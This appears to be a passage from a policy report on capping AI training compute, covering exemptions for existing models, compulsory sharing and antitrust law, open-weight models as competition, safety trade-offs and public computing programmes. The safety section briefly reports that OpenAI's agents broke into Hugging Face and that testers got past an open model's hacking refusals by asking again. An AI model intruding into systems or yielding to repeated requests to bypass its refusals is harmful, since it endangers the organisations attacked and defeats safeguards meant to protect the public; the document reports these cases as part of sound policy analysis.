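Governments could also control the hardware rather than the copies of a model. Aguirre describes chips that run a model only as long as a regulator keeps renewing its licence. He thinks current chips already have the hardware for a first version, but Scher and colleagues estimate that mechanisms secure enough to resist a capable state need another two to five years of development. A phone call to the company may be enough to shut down an ordinary commercial service, and Miotti proposes regular drills in which the government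 has OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

### If the old models are already dangerous

Barnett's exemption rests on a broad definition of catastrophic danger, which covers any model that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to build a model that would, or be modified to do either. Some models of late 2026 may well meet that definition. When Amodei called for a slowdown, he pointed to AI's help in building its successors and to the Hugging Face attack. Substantial help with AI research is enough to meet the definition, even though neither fact shows that a model could cause a catastrophe by itself. A model that gives such help loses its exemption by Barnett's own reasoning, and safety and competition then both favour restricting it.

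The case for exempting existing models is also in tension with the case for a low cap. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. That uncertainty applies equally to Grok 4, which was trained with far more compute than the cap would allow. A defender of the exemption could answer that millions of people have used the old models without a catastrophe, whereas a new model has no such record. That is a reasonable answer for a model that has been on sale for a year, but not for one that its developer finished the week before the cap took effect.

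Exempting every model that exists when the cap starts also gives developers a reason to rush to finish large training runs. A company that completed a run of 10^28 FLOP just before the start would keep its lead over entrants for 8.4 years, compared with 5.7 years for Grok 4. A government could prevent this by exempting only models released before it announced the negotiations. This rule would be mildly retroactive, but it would not take away any service that people already relied on.

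If a dangerous model exists and nobody can prove it was deleted, governments would have to monitor inference. Barnett suggests looking for forbidden work, such as weapons development or AI research, or verifying that chips run only approved models. Both methods would have to cover small groups of chips, because the sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold one of the top open models. Governments would therefore have to shrink the unmonitored allowance, and as with a falling cap, universities and small companies would bear most of the burden.

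An emergency power over individual models would be less intrusive. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the deployment, internal use or training of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones up to 90 days each. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and other models trained on it, so the owner couldn't just switch to a close variant. Because the power depends on risk rather than FLOP, it could stop a dangerous model below the cap and leave harmless ones above it on sale. But it would do little about entrenchment, since the suspended model's customers would mostly move to another incumbent.

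## Requiring owners to share access to their models

A government could also let a model trained above the cap stay in service but require its owner to share it with competitors. How much this helps an entrant depends on what the owner has to share and how much it may charge.

### Forms of access

| Form | What an entrant gets | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Service to everyone on equal terms | The same price, speed and quality as any other customer | The weights, the terms of use and the profit |
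| Ban on clauses against building competitors | Freedom to use the model's outputs in developing its own | Technical defences, such as hiding the model's reasoning |
| Right to post-train or distil | Its own version of the model, or a smaller model trained on the outputs | The weights |
| Licensed weights for vetted companies | A service that it can run and modify by itself | Its staff, methods, training data and customers |
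| Escrowed or public copy | Insurance against losing the model, or a second supplier | Full control until somebody releases the copy |

*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes that providers of all leading models be required to serve customers equally, whether or not training compute is capped. Providers could not discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality, or cut off customers that compete with them. The paper's main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that ran on Claude. Anthropic cut off its access in mid-2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Equal service would have protected Windsurf, but it only lets an entrant build products on somebody else's model.

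OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. If a law voided these bans, an entrant could openly use a model trained above the compute cap to write training examples or grade its own model's answers. The owner could still block accounts that buy suspiciously large amounts of text, so the law would also have to require owners to sell to entrants who want to train on the outputs.

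A right to post-train or distil models can conflict with the cap itself. If the law counts a teacher's compute towards its student's total, distilling from an above-cap model would be illegal even with the owner's permission. Post-training has a similar problem if the law limits a model's cumulative compute, because all entrants would share one limit. A hundred entrants splitting 10^23 FLOP equally would get 10^21 each. For a model with 42 billion active parameters, that is enough for about one of the thirty steps in Xiaomi's reinforcement learning run. To avoid this, the limit would have to apply to each entrant's version separately.

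A trusted third party could hold a copy of the model's weights in escrow and release it only after a specified event, such as the owner going bankrupt or withdrawing the model. Businesses already do this with the source code of software they depend on. Escrow does little for competition before the weights are released, but it would protect customers from losing a model that nobody may legally rebuild.

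### American antitrust law

An entrant might seek access in court under existing law. American courts generally let a company choose its customers. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) describes the usual exception, in which a monopolist controls a technology that its rivals need and refuses to sell them access, or sells it only on discriminatory terms. Lawyers call such a technology an essential facility. Pitofsky's *The Essential Facilities Doctrine Under United States Antitrust Law* traces the idea to a 1912 case about railroads that jointly controlled the terminals at St Louis.

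A federal appeals court set out the standard test for requiring a monopolist to share a facility in 1983, in MCI's suit against AT&T over access to local telephone networks. The plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist refused access, and that sharing it was feasible. A compute cap makes the second part easy to prove, because duplicating the model would be illegal. The first part is harder to prove, because several rival companies own models above 10^24 FLOP and a court would probably not call any of them a monopolist. The test better suits a cap that leaves only one company with a better model than everyone else's.

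Even then, the entrant would probably lose because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law required local telephone companies to share their networks, and an AT&T customer sued Verizon for filling rivals' orders badly. The Court rejected the claim, holding that the essential facilities doctrine has no purpose where another law already provides access, and that antitrust suits add little where a regulator is supervising the industry. According to Creighton and Jacobson (2012), the Court also reasoned that forced sharing weakens the incentive to invest and turns judges into central planners who have to set its terms. The Court adopted the scholar Phillip Areeda's advice, quoted in Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*, that no court should impose a duty to deal that it can't explain or reasonably supervise.

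The U.S. Supreme Court still allowed for liability in cases like that of a ski company in Aspen, which ended a profitable arrangement with its only local competitor and refused to sell it lift tickets even at the retail price. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf partly resembles this, because Anthropic had willingly sold Windsurf access and kept selling access to others. A demand for weights looks much more like the Verizon case, because the owners of closed models don't offer their weights to the public. But the Court placed even the Aspen case at or near the outer limit of liability.

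Guggenberger (2021), in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy*, reports that people across the political spectrum want to revive the doctrine for online platforms. If Congress were already passing a compute cap, it could write a duty to share into the same law without waiting for the courts to agree, as it did for telephone networks in 1996. Courts struck down many of the sharing rules that regulators wrote under the 1996 law, which suggests that the details of a new duty would need careful drafting. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new expert agency to enforce both competition rules and safety testing. A duty to share would need some such agency because disputes about slow or degraded service are frequent and technical.

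### European law

European competition law is more favorable to entrants. Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, and a refusal to deal can be an abuse. The strict test comes from the 1998 Bronner case, in which a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger one's home delivery network. Under that test, a refusal is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting access, that company has no actual or potential substitute for what it requested, and the refusal has no objective justification.

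In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied an easier test than Bronner to Google, which had kept an app for charging electric cars off Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The app's developer didn't have to prove that Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had built the system for other companies to use. The easier test probably also covers an owner's refusal to sell ordinary access to its model, since owners sell that access for other companies to build on. The weights are for the owner's own use, so an entrant that wanted a copy would have to pass the Bronner test.

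Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, argues for a strict standard for requiring owners to share access to their models. He points out that the large technology companies are still competing to lead this market, and that easy access for rivals would reduce their incentive to invest in it. He also expects efficient open models to reduce the need for access, though he concedes that conflicts will follow if the market tips towards one closed model. A cap on training compute would undermine much of this argument, because it would legally end the contest to build larger models and could leave one company's model ahead for years.

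The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, so that regulators can avoid the slow process of proving abuse. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers, which do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and 23 services, none of which is an AI model. The Commission proposed no changes to the law, and Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* notes that it did not add a category for generative AI. According to the European Commission's *DMA Review*, officials will consider whether some AI services count as "virtual assistants", a category already in the law. In January 2026 the Commission also opened two proceedings to specify how Google must give competitors access to search data and let their AI services work with its systems. These measures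 could help an entrant improve its model and reach customers, but the entrant would first need to have a model.

The most forceful European action on AI access so far concerns WhatsApp. Meta had barred rival AI assistants from the messaging service, then offered to readmit them for a fee. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms while an antitrust investigation continued. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the order can last until June 2029 and that Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors". According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission found that Meta's paid offer did not restore meaningful access.

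Meta objected that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would now use a paid product for free. The complaint is self-interested, but equal access does have a real problem, because incumbents can claim it too. A law meant to help newcomers could reserve cheap access for companies that own no model above the cap.

### What compulsory patent licences achieved

Nobody has forced a company to license a leading AI model, so the best evidence comes from patents. International trade rules let a government license a patent without the owner's consent, normally after attempts to negotiate a voluntary licence have failed. Two American cases of compulsory licensing were large enough for economists to measure the effects.

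In 1956 the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared these patents with closely matched patents owned by other companies, using citations in later patents to measure how much inventors built on each one. A 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the licensing increased citations by 17%, mostly from young and small companies. But the increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still made its own equipment and ran the network that bought it, so a free patent was of little use to anyone who wanted to sell telephone equipment.

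In the other episode, the United States confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents from German and other enemy owners during the First World War. Between 1919 and 1926 it licensed 727 of them to 326 American companies. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, sorted nearly 130,000 patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow technical fields, of which 336 had received at least one licence. After the war, American inventors produced 0.151 more patents a year in a licensed field than in an unlicensed one, an increase of nearly 25% on the average of 0.619. Companies may have sought licences in fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and Voena ran the same comparison on French inventors, who couldn't use the licences, and found no effect.

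The full benefit came eight or nine years after the licences, once American companies had learned to make the chemicals. During a court case in 1923, a skilled American chemist tried to make a German gout drug from the confiscated patents and failed. The German company BASF had left critical details of its ammonia process out of its patent, and American companies needed almost a decade to replicate the process.

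A patent publicly describes roughly how an invention works but bars others from using it, so a licence gives permission but little practical skill. A copy of a model's weights, by contrast, works on the first day but reveals little about how the owner trained the model. An entrant with licensed weights could therefore sell a good service at once, without the eight-year wait seen in chemicals, and still be unable to build the next model. If learning the owner's methods also took eight years, the entrant might by then have caught up with Grok 4 without a licence.

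The Bell result is the more worrying of the two for AI. Forced sharing helped companies in markets where Bell wasn't trying to keep them out. By analogy, access to an above-cap model might help a company that makes hospital software a lot but barely help one that makes a rival chatbot, especially if the model's owner still controlled the customers, the chips or the phone's operating system.

### What the owner may charge

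In the earlier pricing example, buyers value the sole owner's model at 100. The owner charges 50, and serving the model costs 10, so the owner earns 40. Suppose the law now lets entrants resell the model for a fee.

One well-known formula, the efficient component pricing rule, sets the fee like this:

access fee = cost of providing access + profit the owner loses on the sale

Here the fee is 10 + 40 = 50. An entrant can't charge buyers more than 50 for the same model, so it earns nothing by reselling it. If the entrant spends 5 to add a records tool worth 15 to a hospital, it can charge the hospital 65 and keep 10. The entrant can profit from useful additions, but the owner still earns 40 and buyers pay as much as before for the model itself. Like compensation for lost profits, the fee would pay the owner for an advantage that the law created.

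If the fee instead equals the cost of service, entrants compete the price down to 10 and buyers gain 90 rather than 50, but the owner recovers none of what it spent on development. A compromise is to add a share of that spending to the fee, assumed to be 15 per buyer a year in the table.

| Access fee | Price to buyers | Buyer's yearly gain | Owner's yearly margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 50 | 50 | 40 |
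| Cost plus lost profit: 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Cost plus a share of development: 25 | 25 | 75 | 15 |
| Cost of service: 10 | 10 | 90 | 0 |

If the model is frozen, the compromise leaves the owner with more than half of what it would otherwise collect. With a fee of 25, the owner collects about 69 per buyer before entrants catch up, compared with 113 if it had no duty to share, because a margin of 15 stays affordable until capped models have closed most of the gap. A regulator could end the charge once the owner had recovered its costs, but it would have to decide which costs count. If the margin of 15 covers all research and the regulator counted only the final training run, the charge would drop to about 1.4, based on OpenAI's 2024 proportion of 9.6%.

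A regulator would also have to monitor what the owner charges its own customers. Suppose the owner charges entrants 45 for access and its own customers 48, and supporting a customer costs 5. An entrant that matches the price of 48 loses 2 on every sale. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Bell Telephone Company v. linkLine Communications, Inc.* (2009) concerned a similar price squeeze on internet providers that leased AT&T's lines. The providers lost because a company with no antitrust duty to deal with rivals has no duty to offer them terms that let them stay in business. European law treats such a squeeze as a possible abuse in itself. An access law could require the owner's retail price to cover the access fee plus the cost of supporting the customer.

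Ordinary per-token prices are too low for distillation. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, an entrant could buy as much text as Xiaomi used for its small student model for $774,000, a tiny fraction of what the teacher cost to develop. An owner would reasonably ask for far more, but there is no market price for judging how much more is fair.

### Theft, misuse and dependence

Each additional company that holds a copy of the weights is another place they could be stolen from. Suppose each company has a 2% chance a year of losing its copy to theft (an invented figure). Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% with one holder and 64% with ten. A government can't recall stolen weights the way it can revoke a patent licence. Licensees could also train away the model's refusals, which takes little compute.

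Vetting licensees would reduce these risks, but security good enough for a dangerous model is expensive, so the companies that passed might mostly be incumbents. A cheaper safeguard is to keep every copy inside the monitored data centres that MIRI's draft already requires, and let entrants run and modify the model there. Equal service poses much less danger, because the owner keeps the weights and its filters still apply. The owner would still need the right to refuse dangerous customers, and it could abuse that right to refuse competitors. A regulator could require written reasons for each refusal and hear appeals within days.

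Access also leaves entrants dependent on the owner, which can see from their traffic which products sell. Ramzanali and Wheeler would forbid providers from using this data to build copycat products. No access rule protects an entrant from the owner's government. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, but a foreign company whose whole business relied on those models would have had nothing to sell in the meantime. Running a licensed copy locally would avoid this problem only if the United States allowed the copy to be exported.

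Ten companies reselling one model also share its faults, so they are no substitute for a second supplier with a model of its own.

### Whether sharing would still discourage investment

Under a compute cap, requiring an owner to share its existing model can't discourage anyone from building a larger successor, because the owner has already paid for the existing model and the law forbids a larger one. This is a reply to the usual objection that companies won't build what they will have to give away. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) raises a similar objection to preemptive remedies over AI training data, arguing that they would harm innovation.

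The patent evidence partly supports this reply. Both American episodes involved inventions that already existed. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that American licensing of German patents after the war was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. German companies may have worked harder once they had American competitors. But confiscation after a lost war is unusual, and a company that expected it to happen again might behave differently.

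The reply covers only pretraining. Owners can still spend on post-training, cheaper inference and safety fixes, and they would spend less if competitors got the results at cost. Like the Bell settlement, a law could cover only what existed on a fixed date, in this case the version in service when the cap began. Entrants allowed to post-train that version could then make their own improvements and keep up, but those given only equal service would be left reselling an ageing model while the owner moved its customers to a better one.

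A developer that expects to have to share its largest model has less reason to rush through one last enormous training run before the cap takes effect, which is good for safety. But if the government later lifts the cap, developers may invest less than they otherwise would because they fear having to share again. A promise to exempt future models would help only to the extent that companies believed it.

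Cheap access may do the most harm to independent developers. At an access fee of 10, a buyer who needs the extra quality gains 90 from the above-cap model. A capped model is worth only 60 to that buyer, who wouldn't take it even for free, and the same is true at a fee of 25. An entrant can sell its own capped model to these buyers at a price that covers its costs only if the fee is about 50, which lets the owner keep its whole profit. Moser and Voena considered whether cheap foreign technology would similarly discourage American companies from inventing their own, and found the opposite in chemicals. But those companies were free to make something better than what they had licensed. Under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, an entrant would need years just to match the licensed model.

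## Open-weight models as competition at the cap

Some developers already give away model weights that a sharing law would force others to license. An entrant can run an open-weight model on its own or rented chips and sell the answers, without a regulator having to set a license fee. If such a model is good enough, the owner of a better closed model can charge only for the difference in quality.

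### What a published model does to prices

In the pricing example, buyers value the above-cap model at 100 and a capped one at 60, and the owner earns 40. Suppose another developer released the weights of its own above-cap model before the cap took effect, and buyers value that model at 90. Competition among hosting companies brings its price down to about 10, the cost of running it, so a buyer who picks it comes out 80 ahead. To match that, the owner of the closed model can charge only 20 and earns 10. If capped models then take 5.7 years to improve from 60 to 100, the closed model's owner collects about 50 per buyer over that period instead of 113.

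Z.ai lists its open model GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens, while Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5 at $50, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Mozilla found that open models carry about a third of AI use but earn 4% of the revenue. Closed models therefore earn about twelve times as much per unit of use, so many buyers evidently think the extra quality is worth paying for. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which a task gets cheap once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep their premium by making new tasks possible. A cap would prevent developers from using larger pretraining runs to make new tasks possible, leaving them with post-training.

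A licence can keep the price of an open-weight model above the cost of running it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, published Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Willison (2026) counted seven companies selling it through OpenRouter, most at the same price. The matching prices could result from strong competition or from companies copying one price list. Kimi K3's licence requires any model-hosting business with revenue above $20 million in twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Under a cap, the publisher of the best open model could use such a clause to collect much of what the owner of a closed model would charge.

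Open-weight models also give entrants a starting point. According to Fortune (2026), the coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build Composer 2, and the American laboratory Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to write early post-training data for its own model. But free models make it less attractive to train a new one. A newcomer that pays $20 million to rent chips for a run at 10^25 FLOP can hardly recover the money if an equally good model is free. As a result, many companies will likely sell AI products but few will train their own models, and the same faults will appear in many products. Developers have already built more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

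### Open models measured against the caps

Training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times MIRI's cap. Moonshot's first model of this size took about the same amount. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that it had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Epoch AI gives training compute and Capabilities Index scores for several later models, with two closed models for comparison.

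| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | Open | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
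| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

The leading open models of late 2026 are bigger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 104 billion active parameters, so its pretraining passed MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP after 1.6 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used as much text as it did for Kimi K2, the run took about 10^25 FLOP. Twice as much text would have taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, and would have passed the cap after 3.4 trillion tokens.

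A cap of 10^24 would therefore put all these models above the cap, and nobody could lawfully replace them. A cap of 10^25 would roughly match the training compute of the best of them now. Under a cap of 10^27, publishers could train models with 50 to 100 times the compute used for Kimi K3.

The table also suggests that Grok 4 is too easy a target for measuring an incumbent's lead. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same less than seven months later with one eighty-sixth of the compute. At threefold yearly progress, the catch-up formula predicts that this would take four years. Epoch AI marks its compute figure for Grok 4 as speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. Moonshot may also have had help, since Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude. Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 times as much compute as MIRI's cap allows, a gap that would take one to two and a half years to close if methods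 improve two- to fivefold a year. Entrants at the 10^24 cap would then match Grok 4 in 2027 or 2028, much sooner than the earlier estimate of four to nine years, provided they could still learn from stronger models.

The South Korean company Motif Technologies may nearly be able to compete at the cap. It pretrained a model with 13.2 billion active parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens, using 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, just inside the cap. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the result as competitive with leading open-weight models. The best closed models would be much harder to match. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 points in September, 18 more than Kimi K2.5.

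### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time since a closed model first matched the best current open one. Epoch AI's average for January to May 2026 was four months, or eight points. But the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points takes nearly seven months, so four months is probably too low.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models' hacking skill. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. Models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as a model nearly seven months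 older. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. AISI didn't tune the open models for its tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Other estimates of the lag vary mostly with the kind of test. Hugging Face's autumn report puts it at two to five months on a composite leaderboard. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

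Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November, shows the same contrast. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. On Agent Arena, which draws on more than 17,500 real sessions with users, it ranked first among open models but only thirteenth overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Open models generally seem to lag by about six months, and by somewhat more on unfamiliar work.

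Part of this lag comes from scale, and a cap could remove that part. GPT-5 used about eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, but under a cap of 10^25 the successors to both would use the same amount. Publishers would then mainly have to copy post-training, which they seem to do well. Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model for GLM-5.3 and said that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

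A badly designed cap could instead preserve the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. If the law lets owners keep post-training closed models that exceed the cap, but counts those models' training compute against anyone who distils from them, open-weight publishers lose a way to catch up, at no loss to the leaders.

MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on each post-training run is less restrictive for publishers. It allows about 120 billion tokens of reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, somewhat more than the 90 billion in Xiaomi's run. A run at the limit would cost between $0.4 million and $1.6 million at late November's rental price. An entrant under MIRI's cap would probably do better to post-train an old open model than to train a new one at 10^24 FLOP.

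Open models would help competition least under a cap of 10^27 FLOP. A publisher that wanted to keep up would have to spend $2 billion renting chips for one training run and then give the model away.

### Who can run these models and who will publish them

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes in a compressed 4-bit format. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored have only 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a hospital that wanted to run the model on its own machines would need a declared facility or space in someone else's declared facility. It could still run gpt-oss-120B without one, because that model's 4-bit weights fit on a single H100.

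Serving millions of customers takes far more chips, and Moonshot ran short of them. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3. Krywko suggests that publishing the weights made commercial sense because the model could then spread on other companies' hardware. This dependence on other companies' hardware would limit competition under a regime that also capped chip production. Dozens of hosts might sell the same open model, but most would rent chips from the few large companies that own them.

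Companies that publish model weights can also stop doing so. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through their owners' services, although both companies have published the weights of other models. A developer that is behind has good reason to publish, because free weights attract users away from the leader and it could not have charged much more than its rivals for access anyway. A cap weakens that reason, because once a developer's model is as good as the law allows anyone to train, it may prefer to sell access.

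Buyers need only one developer to publish a good model, though. If five developers could each train a model at the cap, and each had an independent one-in-three chance of publishing it (an invented figure), the chance that at least one model would be published is 87%.

Most of the likely publishers of open-weight models at the cap are Chinese. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai made the strongest open models of 2026. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), which presents them as an answer to a Western oligopoly. Xinhua is a state news agency with an interest in that story, but the download figure comes from Hugging Face. Beijing could order these companies to stop releasing new models, leaving American and European buyers with only the copies they already had. Those copies would keep working, so this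 dependence is less dangerous than renting a closed model from a foreign company.

Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in July that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". Any company that sells closed models has a reason to oppose free competitors, so his warning is better evidence that open models hurt incumbents than that they harm the public.

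### The safety objection

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a filter or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. Anyone can copy the file and run it in private, and can often undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

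Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Epoch AI's work on Firefox supports him. GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

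Open models' lag behind closed ones is bad for competition but useful for security. AISI treats it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before everyone has the same abilities without safeguards. A cap that let open models catch up would remove that time, though it would also slow the arrival of new abilities that defenders must prepare for.

A government could keep some of the delay by letting developers publish a model's weights only after a comparable closed model had been on sale for six months. In the pricing example, the closed model's owner would earn 40 a year from each buyer instead of 10 during the wait, which costs each buyer an extra 15. That is a small amount to pay for six more months to repair software. The wait would help much less against biological weapons, because hospitals and vaccine makers can't prepare for a new pathogen in six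 months.

### The dispute over Plan A's ban

Plan A, the proposal by Kokotajlo and colleagues to delay superintelligence until 2040, would ban new advanced open-weight models. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects mainly because of surveillance. Plan A would put nearly all AI computing where governments could physically read what passes through it. Worldwide, it would set aside only 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that keep no record of what people ask, compared with 100 billion for services without that protection. Without new open models, people who wanted an advanced model would have to use the monitored machines.

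A commenter replied that very few people run open models locally and that ordinary regulation or poor economics would probably end competitive open models anyway. The critic answered that open weights protect more people than those few. A medium-sized company can run a model on servers it controls, and customers can choose a host that specialises in privacy. Even people who do neither benefit from having the option, much as widespread encryption protects people who seldom think about it. The commenter accepted that losing open models would hurt privacy, but was unsure how much the option matters when hardly anyone uses it. The critic also thought a ban was likely, but saw no reason to stop opposing it.

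One Plan A author conceded in reply that the plan "would still work OK" without the ban and with far more private computing, meaning that it would still beat the alternatives proposed so far. When a commenter predicted that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, an author agreed that they probably would eventually, but hoped that the defences in the scenario's early 2030s, and later a robot economy that made people less dependent on the natural environment, would prevent the worst. Relying on defences that nobody has built yet is a large risk, and that risk is a stronger argument for the ban than any the critic's essay makes against it.

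The ban would harm competition less under Plan A than under MIRI's draft, because Plan A's entrants could read the leaders' research and train near-frontier models of their own. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 and its restrictions on research, an old open model might be the only strong model an entrant could modify without an incumbent's permission. MIRI's draft leaves those models in use.

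## Publicly funded computing for new developers

A newcomer that builds on an open-weight model still depends on another developer to train it. Governments could instead supply the computing that universities, small companies and public bodies need to train their own models up to the cap. A government can grant time on its own machines, set up a public developer that trains and publishes a model, or reserve part of private data centres for newcomers. Several governments already do at least one of these to support research and depend less on foreign suppliers, but none designed its programme with a cap in mind.

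### The main programmes in late 2026

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers time on computers that federal laboratories, universities and companies contribute. NSF counts more than 800 projects and is turning the pilot into a permanent programme. A new operations centre will receive $35 million over five years, but according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026), the award is for coordination, a web portal and user support.

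CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the NAIRR pilot's machines together equalled about 5,000 H100s. Most of them were being used for other science, and the hours set aside for AI projects came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed. At 40% utilisation, all the AI projects together would have 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than one training run at MIRI's cap. One machine, Summit, provided 87.5% of the capacity and was due to close that October. Companies have helped to make up the shortfall. Voltage Park, a cloud company, pledged a million H100-hours, slightly more than CSET's full-speed total for AI projects (*5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*).

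California's SB 53 calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing resource that has no computers yet. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the plan. The state left CalCompute out of its budget in May, so an independent group took over the planning with the responsible agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The group has asked for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund.

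In November the agency recommended that the state own and run CalCompute so that independent researchers can test advanced models. It proposed funding this with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to outside verifiers. If those fees came to $100 million a year and the surcharge were 10% (both invented figures), the $10 million raised each year would rent enough H100s for about five training runs at 10^24 FLOP.

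Britain already has a large supercomputer that small companies can use, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which contains 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. It belongs to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), along with a smaller machine in Cambridge. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, spending on the two will reach about £350 million by 2030, and the government has promised another £1 billion to expand capacity twentyfold.

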